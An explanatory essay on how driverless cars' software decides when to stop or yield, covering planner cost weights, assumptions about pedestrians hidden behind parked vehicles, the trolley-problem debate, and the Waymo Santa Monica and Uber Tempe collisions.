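# Should driverless cars be allowed to decide when to stop or yield?

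## What it means for a car to decide to stop or yield

A driverless car does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather, with nobody in it responsible for driving. It must decide when to stop and when to yield, which means letting another road user go first by slowing, waiting or stopping. Human drivers make most of these choices by habit. A driverless car's software makes them using instructions, numerical settings and training that people supplied long beforehand. Each choice divides risk and delay among passengers, pedestrians, other drivers and animals, so whether to let cars make these choices is a question of ethics and law as well as engineering.

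### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 miles per hour towards a marked crossing without a traffic light. A woman stands at the kerb, looking at her phone. She may be about to cross, or she may be waiting for a friend.

To stop for a pedestrian standing beside the road, the software first has to detect her. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) send in readings, and a program groups some of them into one upright, stationary object. The software then classifies the object by assigning a probability to each possible label. The label matters because a pedestrian, unlike a litter bin, may walk into the road. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of how this step can fail. As a car nears a crossing at night, poor light and a partly blocked view lower the confidence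 of the classification. The system cannot tell whether the object is a pedestrian or something stationary, so the car responds late and nearly hits it.

After the software classifies an object as a pedestrian, it predicts where she might be in one second or in three. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, gives an example of the output in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), which first appeared in a journal in 2016. The software might report 90% confidence that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. Those figures alone don't determine whether the car should change lanes.

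The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, decides when to stop or yield. It scores several short-term plans for the car (hold 30, slow to 20, brake to a stop before the line) and sends the best-scoring one to the controls, which apply the brakes if needed. A fraction of a second later, it repeats the process with new readings.

Because the car chooses repeatedly, a good choice has to account for what comes later. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected driverless cars to rely on a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model, the software can't directly observe the true state of the world. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over the present and the future,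 with later rewards counting for less. At the crossing, easing off delays the passenger by about a second but gives the software time to observe again, and half a second later the woman may have turned her back to the road. Exact solutions take too much computing for a real street, so engineers approximate, and Roff points out that an approximation isn't guaranteed to find the best action.

Some newer systems use one neural network trained to do several of these steps together, which makes it harder to find the point at which the car "decided" to stop or yield.

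### How a level of caution gets into a car

Detection, classification and prediction deal mainly with facts. To choose between holding speed and slowing, the planner also needs a level of caution, meaning how much speed, time and comfort the car gives up to lower the chance or severity of a collision. Engineers can set this level with a fixed rule or a numerical weight in the planner's calculations, or the car can learn it from recordings of human driving.

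A fixed rule is an instruction that the planner may not trade off against anything else, such as "never enter a crossing while a pedestrian is on it". Such rules are easy to state and fairly easy to check, but they work badly when they conflict or when none of them applies. *Risk Management Core* (2023), an engineering paper that builds on Goodall's work, recommends weighing risks instead because that method always yields some action, whereas a set of rules may show only that the rules conflict. Goodall gives the example of a proposed ranking under which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. A car that followed this ranking strictly might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if braking would have led to a much milder crash.

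A cost weight is a number that tells the planner how bad one outcome is compared with another. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets out the standard theory behind such numbers. Begin with the possible worlds, here one in which the woman steps out and one in which she stays put. An action such as braking leads to some outcome xᵢ in each world ωᵢ. Give every outcome a number u(xᵢ) for how good or bad it is, and every world a probability cr(ωᵢ). The rule of maximising expected utility then selects the action with the largest total of

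cr(ω₁)·u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)·u(x₂) + … + cr(ωₙ)·u(xₙ).

Sensors and past data can supply the probabilities, but whoever sets u makes a value judgement about what matters and how much, which the facts alone do not settle.

Public authorities already make judgements of this sort. Goodall cites two values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing one death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. A planner could use these values to decide whether to slow down at the crossing. Delaying one passenger by two seconds costs about three-quarters of a cent, so slowing down is worth it if it lowers the chance of a death by more than roughly one in 1.3 billion. If it also delays ten people in the cars behind by two seconds each, the reduction has to be eleven times as large, about one in 116 million. This illustration leaves out injuries, and a maker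 may use quite different weights. Goodall also warns against using the official value of a life when a particular person will almost certainly die. People do not consult it when they decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and he suggests that the weight on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

Learned driving is harder to inspect. Engineers train a neural network to reproduce what human drivers did in a large set of recordings. If those drivers mostly rolled past people who were looking at their phones, the network will tend to do the same. Nobody explicitly set how much weight to give a pedestrian's safety, and possibly nobody asked what it should be. Such recordings are also likely to contain racial bias, as the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich points out in a 2018 essay for The Conversation. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians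 as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer before they could cross. A car that copied those drivers faithfully would treat black pedestrians the same way. Engineers still choose which drivers to record, which recordings to discard and what to correct afterwards. These choices about data also affect how cautious the car is, which is easy to miss.

A single car can combine learned predictions, weights for delay and comfort, and a few rules that nothing may override.

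### Meanings of "the car makes a moral decision"

People can mean very different things when they say that a car makes moral decisions, and some of the disagreement about driverless cars comes from switching between these meanings.

The least demanding claim is that the car's choice has moral consequences. If the car keeps going at 30 miles per hour past a woman at the kerb, it puts her at risk to save someone else time. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, predicted that computer-driven cars would assess changing risks as they drove and decide how much risk was allowable for themselves and other road users. In this sense every driverless car makes moral decisions, and so, to a small degree, does a traffic light that gives slow walkers too little time to cross.

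A stronger claim is that the car applies priorities that people gave it. The choice has moral consequences and follows from someone's ranking of what matters, which the software applies in a place its designers never saw. Roff says such algorithms are "not moral agents" but "make morally important decisions". She thinks it is absurd to hold the car to a duty not to kill, but sensible to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

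In its strongest sense, "the car decides" means that the car forms its own priorities. It would have to conclude, for example, that a pedestrian's safety matters more than its makers had specified, and brake for that reason.

Cars on the road in 2026 clearly fit the weakest claim, and they fit the stronger one wherever people wrote the rules or set the weights. Learned driving fits the stronger claim more loosely. Its priorities came from the drivers in the recordings, but those drivers never offered them as instructions, and the engineers may not know exactly what they are. There is no good reason to apply the strongest claim to these cars. An unforeseen response is not in itself a priority, though a trained system can surprise its makers, and Roff warns that it may act unforeseeably when it meets something quite new on the road. A later section discusses whether a machine could be a moral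 agent and who is responsible when it is not.

### From crash dilemmas to ordinary driving

For some years most writing on the ethics of driverless cars dealt with crashes. The first papers in philosophy and ethics journals appeared in 2014, a few years after legal scholars took up the subject, according to *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018). Many writers borrowed from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The puzzle is to explain why most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, when either act would kill one person to save five.

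In the car version of the trolley problem, braking cannot prevent a collision and the software must choose whom to hit. Keeling defines a trolley case by four conditions: the car has exactly two options, it has full information about each option's outcome, each option distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and no option satisfies every party. The Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented cases like these to the public. Chen and colleagues report that it gathered roughly 40 million answers from 233 countries.

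Himmelreich expected to work on such dilemmas. He recalls in The Conversation that when he joined engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre, he was surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. In 2018 he published four objections to making trolley cases central to the field.

Himmelreich questions whether trolley cases can occur at all. A trolley case needs a collision that the car cannot avoid, but also enough control for the car to choose whom to hit. At low speed the car has control, but it can usually stop, or the harms are unequal because a pedestrian may die where a passenger would only be hurt. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car has little control. This worry depends on engineering facts, and Himmelreich does not claim to have proved it.

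He also objects that trolley cases suit only one style of design, in which the car follows an explicit principle. Much of the software in question instead learns from examples. Someone who thinks only about trolley cases will therefore overlook the moral side of choosing one design method over another.

Himmelreich also doubts that answers to trolley cases would be useful. In a trolley case, one person is asked for the right answer, but people disagree deeply about such answers and still have to share the roads, so he thinks the problem calls for a political compromise. Even an answer everyone agreed on might not apply to a slightly different case, or to one in which the outcomes are uncertain. He also objects that intuitions about strange, simplified situations are poor evidence.

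Goodall argued in 2016 that almost everything in road safety is a matter of probability, from the sensor readings to the chance that a given passenger survives a given impact. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a similar case that year. Nyholm later restated it, saying that writers on the trolley problem consider only a few morally relevant factors, set aside legal and moral responsibility, and assume the outcomes are known. People who program cars in advance do not know which situations the cars will meet, so they have to work with estimates of risk.

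Some evidence suggests that the difference between certain outcomes and risks matters to the public too. In surveys where deaths are certain, people tend to want other people's cars to minimise total harm and their own car to protect them. In an experiment by Sebastian Krügel that presented risks instead, participants wanted cars to do more than avoid collisions, and they accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users.

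Keeling replies to the critics that uncertainty affects how a planner combines outcomes across possible worlds but does not settle how bad each outcome is, which is the question trolley cases address. Physicists learn about real gases from the ideal gas law although no ideal gas exists. Similarly, an imagined crash can show that killing someone differs morally from letting someone die, and designers can then take the difference into account. This seems right, since nobody can calculate an expected utility without first deciding what has utility. But trolley cases compare deaths with other deaths, while the planner at the crossing has to compare a very small chance of a death with two seconds of delay. Deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save five does not determine how to weigh that risk against the delay.

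Himmelreich gives two reasons for studying such everyday cases. The first is that they demand specificity. A person told to "slow down if she might cross" can use experience to account for the hour, the neighbourhood and the car close behind. Developers have to settle how software handles such details, either in numbers or through training. The second reason is scale. One driver who passes crossings a little too fast makes almost no difference to the number of people hurt in a country, but a line of code governs every car that runs it, at every crossing. In Himmelreich's phrase, "algorithms become policy". Suppose a fleet passes people at the kerb a billion times a year, no single pass looks like a dilemma, and a slightly bolder setting adds a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of hitting someone each time. That setting would injure or kill about ten more people a year.

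Driving at a useful speed always carries some chance of harm. Himmelreich notes that any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to stop for a child who runs out at the last second.

Rare dilemmas will still occur. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an earlier chapter by Goodall, starts from the premise that even sophisticated automated vehicles will continue to crash. Nyholm argues that handing control to a human at the last moment is no solution because human reactions are often too slow, and that declining to program for crashes would be like leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was thought unsinkable. Even rare cases can add up. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* uses an estimate of 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year, so one trolley case every 12 billion miles would still mean about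 1,000 a year. Himmelreich accepts that rarity alone is no argument against trolley cases.

Researchers still disagree about how to program cars for these dilemmas. Rebecca Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, uses the physics of braking and steering to argue that the car should make its best emergency stop. In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair consider how the law should regulate such dilemmas and give weight to public opinion about whom to save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews the book sympathetically but finds the engineer's point of view missing, and concludes that cars in a crash should brake by default rather than swerve. If Davnall and Hölzer are right, much of the crash problem comes down to how early the car should start to slow and on how much evidence, which is also the problem at a crossing. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical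 Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, is less critical of the trolley comparison than some other writers. He argues that it is always of some use, if only because listing the differences helps to show what matters on real roads.

### Possible answers

People who agree on all the facts above can still disagree about whether driverless cars should be allowed to decide when to stop or yield.

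Some would let the car decide and leave the level of caution to its maker, who would be held accountable through lawsuits and sales. Others would let the car decide only within a level of caution that a legislature or regulator has set for every car. A third group would give the passenger some control, perhaps through a setting that trades comfort or speed against caution within legal limits.

The answer could also depend on the situation. The planner might be allowed to weigh risks at an ordinary crossing but have to follow fixed rules where society has already settled what a car should do, as with a stopped school bus. Or the car might handle routine cases itself and pass doubtful ones to a remote assistant, a person who responds to its queries but doesn't steer it.

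Few people defend either of the two extreme answers for present-day cars. One would let a car act on priorities it had formed itself. The other would leave every choice that puts a person at risk to humans, which would rule out driverless cars on any street where people walk.

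## A parked van that may hide a child

At the crossing, the software could detect the woman at the kerb, but on many streets a parked van hides the person the software most needs to detect. Engineers call an area hidden from the sensors an occlusion. Even a small one can hide a child, and a young child who doesn't know the traffic rules may walk straight out of it.

The sensors return the same readings whether the space behind the van is empty or has a child in it. The car therefore has to rely on an assumption that someone chose beforehand about people it cannot see. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) calculated how much different assumptions reduce a car's speed in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*.

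### The highest speed from which a car can still stop

Suppose a child steps out d metres ahead of a car travelling at v metres per second. For the first t seconds the car does not slow down, because the software has to detect the child and the brakes have to take hold. It covers v·t metres in that time. Then it brakes, losing a metres per second of speed every second, and needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop. It stops short of the child if

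v·t + v²/(2a) < d.

Multiplying through by 2a and solving the quadratic equation for v gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v = √(t²a² + 2a·d) − t·a.

Graubohm and colleagues assumed a reaction time of t = 1 second and braking of a = 6.5 metres per second squared. If the child appears 10 metres ahead, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is √(42.25 + 130) − 6.5, or about 6.6 metres per second (15 mph). The limit is 10.9 metres per second (24 mph) at 20 metres, 3.9 metres per second (9 mph) at 5 metres, and 1.8 metres per second (4 mph), a brisk walking pace, at 2 metres.

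A car that applied this formula to every parked vehicle would crawl down most city streets, so the researchers had it first check whether a hidden person could get in front of it. If the person would need longer to reach the car's path than the car needs to pass the spot, the limit does not apply. The person could still run into the car's side, but that could happen even if the car were stationary.

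For this check, the researchers assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, slightly faster than the child dummy in the tests of Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety. The check also depends heavily on the gap between the car and the van. At the assumed speed, a child reaches the car's path in about 0.6 seconds if the gap is 1 metre, and in about 1.9 seconds if it is 3 metres. A car travelling at 30 km/h (19 mph) needs 13.7 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 1.6 seconds without braking. With a 3-metre gap, the car therefore does not need to slow down at all before a child appears, because it either has room to stop when she does or will have passed before she reaches its path.

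Keeping well away from parked vehicles is therefore the most important precaution against occlusions, according to earlier work that Graubohm and colleagues cite. The hard cases are those where a narrow street or oncoming traffic leaves the car no room to move over.

Sensor position also matters. A sensor on the car's front corner can see round the front of the van before the car draws level, and from then on the hidden area no longer limits the car's speed. A car with sensors only on its roof or behind its windscreen would have to slow down even more. But a roof sensor can often see over a small parked car with a low bonnet and rule out a hidden child from a long way back.

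### Three vans on a narrow street

The researchers first applied the formula to one parked recreational vehicle, too tall for sensors or drivers to see over, on a street with a 50 km/h (31 mph) limit. Oncoming traffic left a gap of 1 metre. The calculated speed limit for the car began to fall about 20 metres before it reached the parked vehicle, and for a short distance was below 1 metre per second.

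They then simulated a harder case, in which the street had a 30 km/h limit and three such vans, and oncoming traffic forced the car to pass each van with only 32.5 centimetres to spare. The car drove the same stretch of about 140 metres under three sets of assumptions. In the first, it made no allowance for hidden people. In the second, it used the moderate values above. In the third, it assumed very slow reactions, braking on black ice and people sprinting out from behind the vans.

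| Result in the simulation by Graubohm and colleagues | No allowance | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest calculated speed limit | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing the vans | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Average speed over the whole stretch | 8.33 m/s | 4.82 m/s | 1.84 m/s |
| Total travel time | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Under the moderate assumptions, the car dropped below walking pace at every van and took 12.3 seconds longer than it would have with no allowance. The researchers describe the braking as extremely uncomfortable and expect such driving to disrupt traffic unacceptably. The extreme assumptions added another 47 seconds. At the lowest speed limit they produced, a car would need more than two and a half minutes to move one metre.

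Even the 29.1-second drive leaves residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the precautions the designers chose. The car can stop in time only if people behave and the road grips as assumed. In winter, braking can fall below 1 metre per second squared. With braking that weak, if a child appeared 10 metres ahead of a car that was obeying the formula and travelling at 6.6 metres per second, the car would hit her at about 6.1 metres per second, almost as fast as if it had not braked. People can run at more than 10 metres per second, and children on bicycles or roller skates easily exceed 1.6 metres per second. A child might also jump out of one of the parked vehicles instead of walking out from between them.

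How large is this residual risk? Graubohm and colleagues say that an estimate would require data on how often people step out from behind parked vehicles in the places where the car drives, and their study has none. The official American values from the previous section ($9.4 million per death prevented, $13.30 per hour saved) at least show what such data would have to establish. A delay of 12.3 seconds costs one passenger about 4.5 cents. The moderate assumptions are then worth adopting if they lower the chance of a death on that stretch by more than about one in 207 million. Moving on to the extreme assumptions costs another 17 cents and would need a further reduction of about one in 54 million. (Both figures leave out injuries and the people waiting in cars behind.)

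The design is based on people walking out at 1.6 metres per second, although everyone involved knows that some children run. The car will be able to stop for people moving at that speed or slower, but it may not be able to stop for anyone faster. Choosing this walking speed therefore means deciding how much risk to children is acceptable for the time saved, even if the engineer who entered it thought of it as a measurement.

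Some of the planners that Graubohm and colleagues review estimate how likely it is that someone is behind the obstacle and slow down in proportion, rather than relying on a single assumed speed. This is probably an improvement, since a car should treat a van beside a school differently from one beside a motorway wall. But someone still has to decide how small the probability must be before the car may keep its speed.

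### Mobileye's objection to assuming the worst

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, considered a car that assumes a person might emerge from any hidden area as fast as a human can run. Graubohm and colleagues quote the company as finding that such a car would have to drive slower than 1 metre per second even when 5 metres from parked cars. Mobileye rejected this as "too defensive" and unlike normal human driving.

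Graubohm and colleagues get the same result from their own model, so the arithmetic is not in dispute. Mobileye is also right that nobody would use a car that drove this way. Its appeal to normal human driving is weaker. Even prudent drivers usually pass parked vehicles without slowing much, but this may be habit more than a considered view about how much risk to children is acceptable. A developer also makes this choice for every car in a fleet.

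Graubohm and colleagues' main criticism concerns Mobileye's safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving that also determine when an automated car is responsible for a collision. For a pedestrian who emerges from an occlusion, the model sets two conditions that the car must meet to escape responsibility:

- The car must not accelerate after the moment when it could first see the pedestrian.
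- Between that moment and the collision, the car's average speed must be lower than the pedestrian's.

The second condition is very demanding because pedestrians are slow and a car cannot brake instantly. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that a car may have to drive below 10 km/h (6 mph) near anything that blocks its view, before anyone appears. Mobileye's test for avoiding blame therefore seems to require much the same slow driving that the company rejects as too defensive. The researchers add that Mobileye does not disclose the assumptions behind its conditions or how it assesses the remaining risk.

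Oddly, the second condition also means that if two cars respond identically when a child steps out, the one that hits a running child may escape responsibility while the one that hits a walking child does not, although the running child was harder to avoid. That may be defensible as a rule about blame, since someone who sprints into the road contributes more to the collision. But a designer can learn very little from it about how many children the cars will hit. Graubohm and colleagues object that the model mainly excludes responsibility and does not show that the risk is reasonable.

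### Should developers choose the assumptions?

Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone which dangerous situations a car does not have to handle without a collision. They say these decisions are beyond developers' competence and require broad public debate.

They argue partly that existing rules leave the decision open. A 2022 European Union regulation requires automated cars to show "risk minimising behaviour" around pedestrians, including hidden ones, but doesn't describe that behaviour. It also requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits someone who emerges from behind an obstruction. The researchers think this is physically impossible in some cases, and it clearly is if a person steps out a metre in front of the bumper. Under American federal guidance, automated cars must yield to pedestrians and keep a safe distance, but the guidance doesn't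 specify a suitable speed beside a parked van. Standard safety tests don't specify one either. In Euro NCAP's test, a child dummy comes out from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h, and the result depends on how well the car responds once the dummy is visible. The test doesn't specify whether the car should have slowed down beforehand.

Developers are better placed than anyone else to measure how quickly their software reacts, how well the brakes grip on wet asphalt and how fast children run. But their engineering training gives them no reason to design for the average child rather than the fastest in a hundred or the fastest in a million.

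The values Graubohm and colleagues chose for their moderate case show how easily such a choice goes unnoticed. Their assumptions about the car are cautious. The braking figure is at the low end of what ordinary cars can achieve, and the one-second reaction time is more than twice the 0.4 seconds that some systems need to classify and track a new road user. But their assumption about the child is fairly lenient, because they used a walking speed and even young children can run at about 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second. The researchers had reasons for each value and state them openly, so readers can object. Outsiders could not do so if a company kept its values secret.

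Leaving the matter to public debate raises practical objections. A consensus may never form, and cars already on the road need a speed setting in the meantime. Adults who drive also have more say in public decisions than children who walk to school, so a majority might well choose a fast speed. And a sensible decision depends on how often people step out from behind parked vehicles, which companies with large fleets are best placed to know.

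These objections make "let the public decide" look incomplete, but they do not show that developers should decide alone. A more workable version would let developers propose the assumptions, require them to publish those assumptions with an estimate of the residual risk, and give someone outside the company the power to reject them. A later section covers who that should be.

The debate would also have to cover street design as well as the car's speed. Graubohm and colleagues point out that a city could change the street, for example by moving the parking, so that nobody can step from a hidden space directly into traffic. If the city will not do that, and nobody is willing to drive past parked vans at walking pace, people have to accept that some of these collisions will continue with automated cars.

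### The same judgement written as rewards and penalties

The formula is a fixed rule. In a planner that weighs risks instead, cost weights encode the judgement about hidden people. Thornton (2018) published the weights for a small planner of this kind in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*.

Thornton, an engineer at Stanford University, simulated a two-lane road with a large vehicle parked where it hid part of a marked crossing. The planner used the partially observed Markov decision process described earlier, and was uncertain whether a pedestrian was on the crossing. It received two kinds of observation: how many small squares of the scene the lidar could not see, and whether a separate detector had found a pedestrian. At each step it chose a speed between 0% and 100% of the desired speed. Thornton gave it three numbers:

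- +100 for reaching the end of the route
- −50 for not yielding when a pedestrian was crossing
- −5 for driving faster than 6 metres per second (13 mph) when it could not see a pedestrian crossing

These weights imply that failing to yield is ten times as bad as driving too fast past a blind spot, and that finishing the route makes up for two failures to yield. If future rewards counted in full, a car that failed to yield for one time step and then finished would score +50, while a car that waited behind the van forever would score 0. The list contains no extra penalty for hitting the pedestrian, so cutting in front of her carries the same penalty as running her over. Thornton was trying to make a small simulation work, not proposing a moral code, but a planner with these weights would still act on that ranking.

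Thornton also made an assumption about hidden people by giving every possible state the same initial probability. Since a pedestrian is either crossing or not, the planner starts with a 50% chance that someone is there, far higher than is justified at almost any real crossing.

Thornton compared the planner with a simpler baseline that reduced the car's speed as the number of unseen squares rose. In one test, the parked vehicle hid the pedestrian, who was standing on the crossing. The baseline car slowed to go round the vehicle, returned to its former speed and narrowly missed the pedestrian. It had adjusted its speed to how much of the road was hidden, without allowing for the possibility that somebody was there.

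The planner made the opposite mistake, slowing to about 2 metres per second and creeping up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to steer round it. Thornton stopped the simulation there and judged that the car was "being too conservative". In a second test, with the pedestrian in plain view, the baseline car stopped properly at the crossing. The planner also stopped, after barely getting round the parked vehicle.

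The weights only partly explain why the car got stuck. The steering software planned a shorter distance ahead at lower speeds, and at 2 metres per second it could no longer find a path round the obstacle. Thornton also used an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. A planner that uses it assigns no value to edging forward for a better view, which is what a careful driver behind a van would do. Thornton thought the approximation suitable because the planner's actions were not meant to gather information, but moving past a van does reveal what is behind it.

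Thornton calls the results preliminary, and two simulated scenes are too few to show that planners of this kind generally get stuck. But they illustrate why a car's cost weights alone would not tell us how cautious it is. The same weight of −50 could produce bold or timid driving, depending on the software's estimate of the chance that someone is hidden and how far ahead it can plan.

### The collision in Santa Monica

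On 23 January 2026 a driverless car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The car belonged to Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, described the collision in a preliminary report that March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school at about 8:30 am and turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. It was travelling at 17 mph when the girl came out from between stopped vehicles and quickly crossed in front of it. The car braked, struck her and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

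Waymo presented the collision as evidence of the car's safety. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

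If those figures are right, the difference matters a great deal, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 14 mph it carries more than five times as much as at 6 mph. The claim is physically plausible, since with the braking value that Graubohm and colleagues use, a driver who started braking about a third of a second later than the Waymo car would have hit her at roughly 14 mph. But the impact speed is Waymo's own figure, and the NTSB's preliminary account confirms only the 17 mph.

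Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears, with the car and the imagined human driver both travelling at 17 mph. It therefore tests reactions and leaves out how fast a car should be going before anyone appears. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, raised that question when it opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency set out to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time and the young pedestrians nearby.

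A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at less than 15.9 mph when she appeared, and had reacted and braked in the same way. Steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. If the impact speed was lower than 6 mph, an even smaller reduction would have been enough. The car had no passengers, and driving a 100-metre block at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds.

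This is hindsight and does not prove that 17 mph was too fast, but it does show that Waymo's claim about reactions and the regulator's doubt about speed can both be correct. If the girl had stepped out two metres closer to the car, 15 mph would not have been slow enough either. Under Graubohm and colleagues' moderate assumptions, the car would have had to slow to walking pace if it had to pass the stopped vehicles closely.

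The posted limits do little to settle the matter, partly because a car can be within the limit and still be going too fast for a street full of children. According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been exceeding the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but it had recently turned the corner and could have been speeding up as it left the 15 mph zone. The NTSB has not said that the car broke the limit.

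#### Where the girl came from

NHTSA's opening document says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, one of several double-parked vehicles in the area. Waymo's statement also says she emerged suddenly from behind a tall SUV. The NTSB, which had video from a school security camera and from the Waymo car, gives a different account. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, walked towards its front and crossed between it and the large SUV stopped ahead of it, a Chevrolet Suburban.

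The difference affects how foreseeable the danger was. Unlike a double-parked SUV, a queue of cars outside a school in the morning is routine, and a parent in the queue may well let a child out early. By the NTSB's account, the Waymo car was passing a row of gaps between cars, any of which might have had a child in it. The queue was also on the car's left, and the car struck the child near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path when it hit her.

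Other details favour Waymo. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to police, the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard. William Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. If Riggs is right, Waymo's attentive driver at 17 mph may be more careful than the people who actually drive on that street.

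Being better than those drivers may still not be enough. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, argues that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but still an unacceptable standard. This is the same dispute as the one over Mobileye's appeal to normal driving. A driverless car that passes a school queue as people usually do, but brakes faster than they can, will hit fewer children, and less hard, but it will still hit some whom a slower car would have missed.

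#### The investigations

Neither agency had announced a conclusion in the latest available reports. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it intends to determine a probable cause and issue recommendations. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation covers about 3,067 Waymo vehicles and includes how they are meant to behave in and around school zones. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentioned that both investigations had been opened but gave no outcome for either.

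NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, determine the speed limit there, and detect children and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers are blank.

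## The 2018 death in Tempe and how sure a car must be before it brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph in Tempe, Arizona. Nothing blocked the car's view of her, unlike in Santa Monica, where stopped vehicles hid the girl until she was almost in front of the car. The Uber car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, from about 350 feet away, and its software tracked her from then on but never braked.

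A car can fail to brake for a real danger, which is called a miss, or brake for a danger that is not there, which is called a false alarm. Software that brakes on weaker evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, so someone has to decide how sure the car must be. Uber's engineers had made that decision long before the car reached Herzberg, mainly out of concern about false alarms.

### The last six seconds

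The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 pm. Streetlights lit the road, the speed limit was 45 mph, and the nearest marked crossing was 380 feet away. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software. A safety driver employed by Uber sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so the car was not driverless in the sense used here.

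| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Movement the software predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switching between vehicle and unknown object | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
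| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The car lost a little speed towards the end because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

The way the software used its labels was a greater problem than the wrong labels themselves, which need not have been fatal because a car should avoid hitting a bicycle too. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label (a vehicle in a lane normally continues along it). Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already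 in the way. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but every few tenths of a second the software treated her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along with the traffic.

The software also did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing, and did not assign them the goal of reaching the other side. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

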